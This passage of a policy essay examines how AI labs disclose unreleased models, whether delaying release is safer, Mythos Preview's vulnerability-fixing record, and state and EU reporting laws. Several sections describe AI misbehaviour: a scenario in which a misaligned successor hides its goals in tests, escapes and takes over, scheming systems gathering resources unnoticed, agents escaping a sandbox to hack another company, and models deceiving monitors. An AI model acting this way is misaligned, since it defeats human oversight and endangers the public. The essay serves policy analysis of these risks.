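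When the penalty for revealing a model is limited, the outcome can also depend on what outsiders expect. Suppose the government's response costs a lab 50 points instead of the model's whole value. If outsiders expect strong labs to reveal their models, they value a silent lab at 10. A lab worth 90 then does better by revealing its model, which leaves it with 90 − 10 − 50 = 30. If outsiders expect strong labs to hide their models, they value a silent lab at 44, so the same lab does better by staying silent. Labs do what outsiders expect in both cases, so two industries with identical costs could have opposite customs.

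A lab above 80 might also reveal as much as it can without triggering a block. If the government acted only on what a lab had proved, a lab at 90 could prove only that it was at least 79. Outsiders, including the government, would soon guess that many labs saying "at least 79" were much stronger. So this works only if officials need firmer evidence to block a model than investors need to buy shares.

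### What revealing costs a lab in practice

The effect on rivals depends on what they learn. Smith distinguishes news that is good only for the firm from news that is also good for its competitors. If a lab shows that it has a large lead that nobody can copy, rivals may give up and compete elsewhere, so the lab has a strong reason to reveal it. If it shows that a new training method works, rivals learn that the method is worth trying and can skip approaches that fail. Announcements of AI capabilities usually have some of both effects. Rivals learn less about a lab's methods from a model's score than from a description of its training, but they still learn what is possible.

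How much a lab loses by revealing a model also depends on what rivals would do anyway. Smith describes an economic model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which a company wants to keep a new competitor out of its market. If the competitor will probably enter regardless, the company might as well tell investors its good news. Similarly, a lab has little to lose by announcing a strong model if its rivals are already spending all they can on training, but more to lose if a rival is still deciding whether to build its next data centre.

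Charnock and colleagues warn that details of a lab's safeguards could also help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. An announcement also shows thieves which weights are worth stealing, but a lab can reduce this risk by improving its security first.

A fixed cost of 10 is unrealistic. Rivals learn more from a more capable model and thieves want it more, so the cost of revealing it probably rises with capability, even if no government intervenes. The strongest labs would then stop revealing their models more gradually than they would under a sudden block at 80.

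Government action is the penalty that most resembles the block in the example. The US showed that this can happen when it imposed export controls in June 2026, though they were temporary and applied to models that Anthropic had already announced. A lab that expects a delay of only a few weeks may well decide to reveal its model.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI announced models in 2026 that they considered unusually dangerous, which the version with a total block would not predict. They may have expected the penalty to be small, or doubted that they could keep the models secret, since a leak had exposed Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. The labs may also care about more than what outsiders think they are worth today. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these disclosure models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's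 admission that its agents had hacked other companies is hard to explain as an attempt to look more capable.

### How a lab can prove what an unreleased model can do

Unravelling works only for claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond seller, who can guarantee a stone's weight, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify the doctor's claim, because it doesn't specify what "best" means. Similarly, others can check a lab's claim that its model proved a particular theorem, but not a claim that its model is the most powerful ever built.

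A mathematical proof is the easiest evidence a lab can give of an unreleased model's abilities, because outsiders can check the proof without using the model. But it shows only that the model is at least capable of producing that proof, not how much more it can do.

Milgrom showed how to interpret selective evidence. If a salesman has 50 facts about a product and the buyer has time for only five, the salesman presents the five best, and the buyer should assume that none of the other 45 is better than the worst of those five. Readers can treat a lab's chosen benchmark scores the same way, but only if they know how many results the lab had to choose from, which labs often don't disclose.

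Outside testers can measure how often a model fails, because they choose the tasks. Charnock and colleagues describe several cases in which labs gave testers access to non-public material. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also let UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test non-public versions of their filters. These testers examined safeguards, but a lab could let them measure capabilities under similar terms. The public would still have to trust the testers, who usually depend on the lab for access. Charnock and colleagues also note that complex tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and that the best models may be approaching the maximum score on some of them, at which point those tests could not measure further improvement.

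A limited preview gives stronger evidence because many organisations try the model on their own problems, and any of them could contradict a false claim. But they may have agreed not to publish what they find, and they may not want to offend a supplier whose best model they can use only by invitation. A preview also costs the lab more, because the lab has to supply the computing power and watch for leaks and copying.

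A claim can also be credible before buyers can check it, because Grossman's argument only requires that they can verify it eventually. If a lab plans to release its model next month, it can publish scores today, knowing that customers will soon catch any exaggeration. Outsiders have less reason to believe the scores of a model that the lab never intends to release, since customers won't get to test it. The longer a lab holds back a model, the harder it is to get credit for what the model can do.

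Grossman suggests that sellers who can't prove quality directly offer a warranty. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss tells clients something about the chance of winning without explaining every past case. A lab could similarly sell answers instead of access. Customers would submit hard problems and pay only for solutions that passed an agreed check. A lab with a weak model would lose money on this offer, so making the offer would be evidence of a strong model. This works best in mathematics and software, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

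Some claims remain practically impossible to prove:

- "We have nothing better in-house." Outsiders would have to search all the lab's servers, and might still miss a model stored elsewhere.
- "The model can't do this." Testers can report that they failed to make it do something, but someone with more time or a better method might succeed.
- "We are ahead of everyone." This depends on what other labs are hiding.
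- "We are waiting for safety reasons." The same delay could have a commercial motive.

Dye's argument depends on the first of these claims being impossible to prove. Because a lab with nothing to reveal can't prove it, a lab that does have something can pretend it has nothing.

### Telling the government but not the market

In the disclosure models described so far, everyone receives the same information. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) observe in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that researchers have neglected the choice of whom to tell. That choice is important for AI labs because they can report to a government in confidence.

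In the version of the example where silent labs are worth 44, suppose the labs at 30 and 90 each send the government an accurate confidential report. Officials now know that one lab is three times as capable as the other. Investors, customers and rivals can't see the reports, so they still value both labs at 44, the average for labs that are silent in public.

A confidential report therefore can't replace an announcement. A lab at 70 is worth 60 after costs if it reveals its model publicly, but 44 if it tells only the government. A lab that wants customers or investors to know how good its model is still has to show them. But a confidential report avoids most of the cost of informing rivals and thieves, as long as the government keeps it secure.

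The market's estimate changes if outsiders can see who has reported. If only labs above 80 have to report, people who learn that a particular lab has done so will raise their estimate of it from 44 to about 90, even if they haven't seen the report. If every large lab reports every quarter, people learn nothing from the fact that one has reported. Visible government action has the same effect as a leak, because a lab that suddenly postpones a launch after talking to officials has probably told them something alarming.

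*Disclosing Information to Interacting Agents* (Eliaz and Forges, 2012) proves that a sender can sometimes do best by telling one recipient everything and another nothing. In the game it studies, two recipients respond to each other, and the more one acts, the less worthwhile it is for the other to act. A government and a stock market don't fit that description well, so the result shows only that such a strategy can be sensible.

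Charnock and colleagues' proposal, with summaries for the public and details for regulators, falls between the two extremes. How much a summary affects the market depends on who decides how vague it is. Suppose a lab says that its model's capability is between 60 and 80. If the lab chose that range, sceptical outsiders should assume 60, just as Grossman's buyers assume the smallest number of apples consistent with the seller's statement. If every lab has to fill in a standard form with fixed 20-point ranges, such as 60–80, outsiders can't treat the vagueness as a sign of low capability, and should assume 70, the midpoint.

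## Is the public safer when a lab delays release but keeps using the model?

Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos Preview while the public could not. Such a delay protects people from outsiders who would misuse the model, but does little about harm that begins inside the lab. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that thieves can steal an unreleased model and employees can misuse it, and that testing before release does little about theft. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view.

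### The case against delaying only the release

The mid-2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that delaying only the public release may leave people less safe. The AI Futures Project published it on its secondary blog, but the author presents the views as personal. Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *AI Futures Research Notes*, lists Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo as the blog's writers, so one of them probably wrote the essay.

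The essay is mainly about takeovers, in which an AI system seizes power for itself or for a small group of people. It assumes that a lab first uses a model internally to build a more capable successor, then releases the successor, which takes over if it is both able and inclined to. Since the takeover comes after the release, the natural precaution seems to be testing the successor and holding it back until it is safe.

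According to the essay, that is probably too late, because the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, and in 2030 its descendant kills humanity. The essay also argues that a lab probably couldn't keep such a model off the market indefinitely. The model might behave well in tests to hide its goals, outmanoeuvre the people who opposed its release, or escape, and competition would push the lab to release it anyway.

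Delaying public release doesn't stop a lab from using the model internally, and it widens the gap between the lab's models and the public's. People outside the lab have less time to understand and react to new abilities, and a few people control the best models. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models, and the public can't use the best ones to reason about events or coordinate a response. The earlier essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicted that, by default, only the leadership, security staff and a few teams would know about the most capable systems for some months. A limited preview helps a little, but the AI Futures Project author thinks it misses most of the benefits of a public release.

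The essay therefore recommends that labs not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment. It says labs should preferably release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research. This is not a general call for speed; in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

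The author holds this view tentatively ("could easily change my mind"). They accept that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and think its effect over roughly one to five years is unclear. They also say that delaying releases might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use, but they want supporters to admit it if that is their aim.

The central premise is plausible for a model that does most of a lab's research, but much less so for one that only helps researchers. *AI 2027* illustrates the danger without showing how likely it is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would have the goals the scenario assigns to it. But the worry doesn't depend on that scenario. Stix and colleagues describe how a "scheming" system, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could gain access to more and more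 resources unnoticed while doing AI research.

### Should labs release a model before it helps build the next one?

After Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a better one, Patel (2026) made a stricter version of the argument in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Under Patel's rule, no model could help build its successor until it had been public for at least 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the reasoning as taking the lower-stakes risk first, since a lab that can't convince itself a model is safe to sell certainly shouldn't let it build the next one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a similar rule and expects it to do little damage to labs' revenue because it pushes them to release their models.

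This reasoning applies well to misalignment but less well to misuse. A model can be unsafe to sell because it would help criminals, yet fairly safe for employees to use for writing code. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because of what outsiders might do with it. A public release would still have told Anthropic something about how the model behaved in unfamiliar situations, but it would also have allowed the misuse the company was trying to prevent.

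A rule that ties internal use to release also gives labs a reason to release too early. A lab that wants to use its new model for research would be tempted to declare its safeguards ready before they are. It might also release the model at a very high price, so that few people could study it. The rule would therefore need to specify what counts as a public release.

### The case for delay

In computer security, an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. The usual convention gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. A model that finds flaws quickly and writes attacks for them makes those 90 days more dangerous, so it helps if defenders get the model first.

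Biology is a harder case than cybersecurity, because no equivalent of a software patch can protect everyone from a new pathogen. *Beware delaying public deployment* agrees that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology, but adds that filters can block dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders than in cybersecurity. A lab with reliable filters can release the model and withhold only the dangerous abilities. Without reliable filters, delay is safer, because one successful attack could kill a great many people.

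A release also helps rivals, who can distil the model or use it for their own research. The essay calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of release, since it speeds up AI development and narrows the leading lab's lead. This objection also fits the essay's premises best, because if the dangerous step is using a model to build its successor, a public release allows more labs to take that step, including careless ones. Labs can try to block requests for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, but the filters may also hinder the outside safety researchers a release is supposed to help.

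Much of the essay's argument about public awareness is against secrecy, which a lab can avoid by announcing the model it withholds, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But an announcement is a poor substitute for letting thousands of independent researchers test the model.

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher, finds that under many of his assumptions it is best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In the AI Futures Project author's view, a pause would come too late if it started after the model had begun to build its successor.

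### What defenders gained from the Mythos delay

The best evidence of a benefit comes from organisations that repaired their own software. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its staff thought the false alarm rate was better than that of human testers. Anthropic selected these results, but Mozilla's figure counts flaws that were fixed as well as reported.

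Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, has been slower to benefit. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models find in such software. The count stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
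| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. It has also not yet reported many of the flaws that the firms confirmed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that this count differs from the figure of 629 because the two define a fix differently. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied. The larger number is the better estimate of repairs, but it may include some that maintainers would have made anyway.

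Even on the higher figure, patches are falling behind the discovery of candidate flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives Anthropic's total for patched flaws in early September as 421. By 2 November that total had risen by 208, while the number of candidate flaws had risen by almost 12,000. People have to check the reports and write the patches, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May.

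Claude also rated the flaws as more serious than maintainers did. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for real flaws covers only the one-sixth of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's later scanning service as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

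VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as evidence against the claim that Mythos is dangerous. But defenders heard about most of these flaws first, so the figure can't show what criminals would have done with the model. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick's author runs a competing AI scanner, so both have an interest in the dispute.

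The public counts leave out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make privately in their own products. Epoch AI, a research group, found a spike in severe flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations and thinks this is almost certainly partly because flaws have become easier to find. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details.

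These figures measure what the model achieved, not the effect of delaying its release. Defenders could also have used Mythos Preview if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April. Companies using the public Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code. That suggests wide access can produce many repairs, although those flaws may have been less serious.

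The delay added time in which attackers lacked the model. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, and Fable 5 came out 18 days later. Most of that software was therefore still unrepaired when the public got an equivalent model. But Fable 5's filters still restricted the strongest hacking abilities, so the defenders' head start continued after the release. Nobody knows how many attacks that head start prevented.

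### Four policies compared

The main choices expose different people to different risks.

| Policy | Misuse by outsiders | Danger from the lab's own use | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | Everyone is exposed immediately, with only the filters as protection | Remains, and rivals can use the model for research too | Anyone can study the model or use it for defence |
| Delay release only | Low unless someone steals the model | Remains, and is harder for outsiders to notice | Very little |
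| Delay internal use as well | Low unless someone steals the model | Starts later, after more safety testing | Very little, unless the lab releases the model during the wait |
| Release to defenders first | Low during the preview, then lower for repaired software | Remains | Partners can use the model, mainly for security |

Delaying internal use is the only one of the four that directly postpones the step that worries the AI Futures Project author. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how it could work. A lab would send an auditor a hash of the model's weights, then use that version only for safety testing during a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because banning it would encourage labs to save fewer versions for testing. The auditor could permit early use in an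 emergency, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

Such a wait would slow a lab's research, and rivals that didn't have to wait would gain an advantage. Stix and colleagues suggest the less drastic measure of testing a model for scheming before internal use, then giving staff different levels of access according to need.

The better policy depends largely on how much of the lab's research the model can do. If it only writes routine code, internal use is a modest risk, and delaying release to give defenders time to prepare may well be worthwhile. If it can run most of the research, internal use is a greater danger than release, and delaying release alone does not reduce it. Evidence that models pass their goals on to their successors, or that labs can reliably detect this, would also change the answer.

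In cybersecurity, the benefit of a delay depends on whether defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model. At the September-to-November pace, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if no new reports arrived. Some of those reports are false or trivial, so the real task is smaller. But OpenAI had a model with comparable abilities within months, so unless repairs speed up, a short head start can protect only the most important software.

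The answer also depends on how well filters resist determined attackers, how much a release speeds up rival labs, and whether outside researchers find dangerous behaviour that a lab's staff miss. Reliable filters would make an early release much safer, while a large boost to rivals would favour delay. Outside testers can measure how well the filters work, but for the most part only the lab knows how much a model speeds up its research and how the model behaves while doing it.

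## What must labs tell governments about unreleased models by law?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed laws meant to get some of this information from labs. For unreleased models, the three state laws rely mainly on the internal-use risk summary, a confidential report on the dangers of a lab's own use of its models, which large labs send to a state agency every few months. None of the three requires a lab to show the government a model before releasing it. California's law took effect in 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's rules have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. No US federal statute requires anything comparable.

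### Whom California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab can't stay under the threshold by counting post-training separately. The law applies to developers as soon as they start training such a model.

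Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing before it has built superintelligence, presumably has little revenue, so it would not have to send California a summary of the risks even if it trained a model above the threshold and used it heavily. It would have to report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

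### What a lab must publish at release

A lab must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, which excludes use by the lab's own staff and access given to outsiders mainly for evaluation. A limited preview probably counts, because the partners use the model for their own work. On that reading, Anthropic owed a transparency report when its Project Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview in April 2026, even though the public never got the model. A system card satisfies the law if it contains the required information.

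Every frontier developer must disclose basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state may receive all this only at release, when the public does, so the report may give officials no time to prepare.

### The internal-use risk summary

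SB 53 also covers models that only a company's employees use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and sends to the office in writing.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do one of the following:

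- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The word "any" leaves a lab a good deal of freedom, because SB 53 does not directly order it to assess the internal use of each model. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the lab assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the lab's oversight. It must also describe how the lab reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The lab has to address these subjects, but it writes the procedure itself. If its framework provided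 for one assessment of internal use a year, the lab might have only one to summarise in four quarters, and it could start using a new model internally the day after finishing it.

The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A lab doesn't have to name the model, give its test scores, or say when staff began using it and what they use it for. One paragraph covering all the lab's internal models might be enough. The lab doesn't have to notify anyone before internal use begins, either.

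SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A lab therefore could not lawfully report that the risk was low after finding a serious danger, though it could honestly report that it had found little evidence of danger if its tests were weak.

### How the assessments became confidential

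An earlier version of SB 53 would have required labs to disclose their internal-use assessments publicly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They replaced public disclosure of these assessments with confidential summaries sent to Cal OES. They also dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

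SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Industry groups including the Chamber of Progress still opposed SB 53, while Anthropic supported it.

The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that the assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold details of a lab's monitoring or a model's hacking methods, but a weaker reason to publish nothing. SB 53 lets labs redact sensitive passages in the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. Lawmakers could have treated internal-use summaries the same way.

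Internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. A summary might therefore reach only a few officials at an emergency agency.

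### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Labs must also report incidents involving unreleased models, and the reporting form must cover whether the incident was associated with internal use.

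The definition is narrow because three of its four categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third category covers harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

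OpenAI may not have had to report the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face under this definition. The hack is not known to have injured anyone, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' escape from their locked environment counted as deceiving OpenAI and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the agents simply found a gap in the security, their escape probably didn't meet that test.

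SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. A lab may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large labs must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

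These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, for example by excluding contractors. A programmer who uses an unreleased model every day and sees it behave dangerously would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would protect the programmer for reporting a suspected violation of law, but many dangerous uses of a model are legal.

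Employees can sue a lab that punishes them for a protected report, but only the attorney general can seek the law's fines, which are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. If a lawsuit accused a lab of hiding a catastrophic risk, the loss of trust would probably hurt the lab more than the fines, especially if its shares were publicly traded.

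### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and lawmakers later amended it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm summary, says the amended act follows the same template as California's SB 53. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), the act's provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's. Large labs must send confidential summaries every quarter, and their frameworks must cover internal use.

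New York gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. California has no such register. But New York's act has no whistleblower provisions like those in California's SB 53, and it covers only models that a lab develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

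The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adopted in July 2026, copies California's thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal use. It has New York's 72-hour deadline and requires large labs to file a disclosure statement, starting in 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

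The main new requirement in Illinois is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the lab or be paid based on the result. The lab must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Since the audit covers whether the lab followed its framework and sent the required summaries, the auditor should be able to compare what the lab told the state with the lab's own records.

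Illinois's audit requirement is the strongest check in any of the three laws, but the lab chooses and pays the auditor, who judges only whether the lab followed its own framework, not whether the framework was adequate. The state receives a redacted report, so the auditor may learn things about an unreleased model that officials never do. Labs must have a framework from 2028, but the law sets no separate start date for the duty to send summaries, so that duty appears to begin with the rest of the law in 2027. For a year, Illinois could receive summaries of assessments that the law does not yet require labs to plan.

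### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 details how labs that sign it will comply.

Whether the Act covers a model that only its maker uses is open to interpretation. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market. But a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, extends those duties to models that a provider builds into an AI system and puts into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most models working inside a lab, because labs connect them to tools, code and other systems. The Act exempts systems built solely for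 scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a lab that uses AI to speed up its commercial development shouldn't qualify. They add that key boundaries of the Act remain untested.

The information regulators would receive is equally uncertain. Under the Code, a lab writes a general framework describing its processes and a detailed Model Report on each model. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the framework for internal systems, because the Model Report is due only when a lab places the model on the market. This fits poorly with their argument about scope, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report should be due as well. The EU could therefore get the most detailed information of any of these governments or some of the least detailed, depending on whether internal use counts, which is still unsettled.

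The same uncertainty affects Article 52 of the Act, which requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Labs that sign the Code also agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. These include serious cybersecurity breaches, so the theft of an unreleased model's weights might be reportable in Europe even if nobody was hurt.

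### What federal statute requires

Congress has not passed a law that requires labs to tell the federal government about unreleased models. A bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a lab's code, training data and weights. The June 2026 executive order on pre-release review is not a statute. General laws can still require labs to disclose some information, as securities law did when Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors.

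CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. As of December 2026 nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so such an act could end the duty to send summaries to California. For now, the three state laws are "essentially a national framework", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

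The table compares the rules for a model that a lab has not released.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Does internal use count? | What the lab sends | Who sees it | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Yes | Summary of any internal-use assessment, usually every three months | Cal OES staff who need to know | No independent checker |
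| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, plus a connection to New York | Yes | A similar summary, and a statement identifying the lab | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No independent checker |
| Illinois act (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Yes | A similar summary, a disclosure statement and, from 2028, an audit report | The state emergency agency and attorney general; the public sees the redacted audit | A yearly auditor, from 2028 |
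| EU AI Act and Code | Placing a model on the EU market; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Probably, if staff in the EU use the model | A general framework and possibly a detailed Model Report | European regulators | Regulators, who can request more documents |
| US federal statute | None | No | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody |

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed federal bill, and found three weaknesses that the four share to varying degrees.

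One loophole is that California and New York both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. It could refer to how long staff use the model, how many tasks they give it, or how much they rely on the results. A lab could also describe months of real work as testing. The ambiguity matters less in California because "extensively" determines when a lab should review its safety measures, while the duty to send summaries covers any amount of internal use. The larger loophole is that the lab decides what to assess.

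Another weakness is that the rules rely on assessments at particular times, while internal models keep changing. A lab that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable because customers build products on it. Staff can retrain an internal model daily, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a lab assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more, even though each change was too small to require a new disclosure under the lab's own criteria.

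Quarterly summaries are slow for 2026. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview only 15 weeks before the public got an equivalent model, and a state would have received one or two quarterly summaries in that time. The EU's Code partly avoids this problem by requiring a new Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, though the lab judges whether a change is material. Capabilities might change, for example, because the model gets more tools or more computing power to work with.

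The most serious weakness is that regulators don't know which unreleased models exist. They can learn about a released model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but a model kept inside the lab produces none of these. Regulators could ask for documents, but they would first need to know that there is something to ask about. Officials will learn from New York's register which labs to watch, but not which models those labs are running. Kwon and Casper contrast AI labs with nuclear power plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which submit their plans to the regulator before starting a trial.

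Their paper came out before Illinois passed its law. The audit should narrow this gap, because an auditor with access to internal records can look for models that the lab didn't mention. But the audit happens only once a year, which worsens the problem of models changing.

AI's rapid change is a reason to keep fixed technical limits out of the law, but it doesn't justify excusing labs from listing the models they are using. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. For instance, if lawmakers had defined extensive use in 2025 by the number of employees using a model, the definition would already miss a model that works through software agents.

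### A model used for five months and never released

Suppose a large lab trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The lab's staff in California, New York, Illinois and an EU country use the model for research from 1 February to 30 June 2028. The lab then retires it without having announced it or shown it to any customer. The lab sends its state summaries on the last day of each quarter.

The table shows what each government would learn and also covers two possible events. In one, the lab discovers on 1 April that the model has been deceiving its monitors in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In the other, thieves copy the model's weights but nobody is hurt.

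| Law | Regular reports | The model deceives its monitors | Thieves copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries on 31 March and 30 June | Report due by 16 April | No report required |
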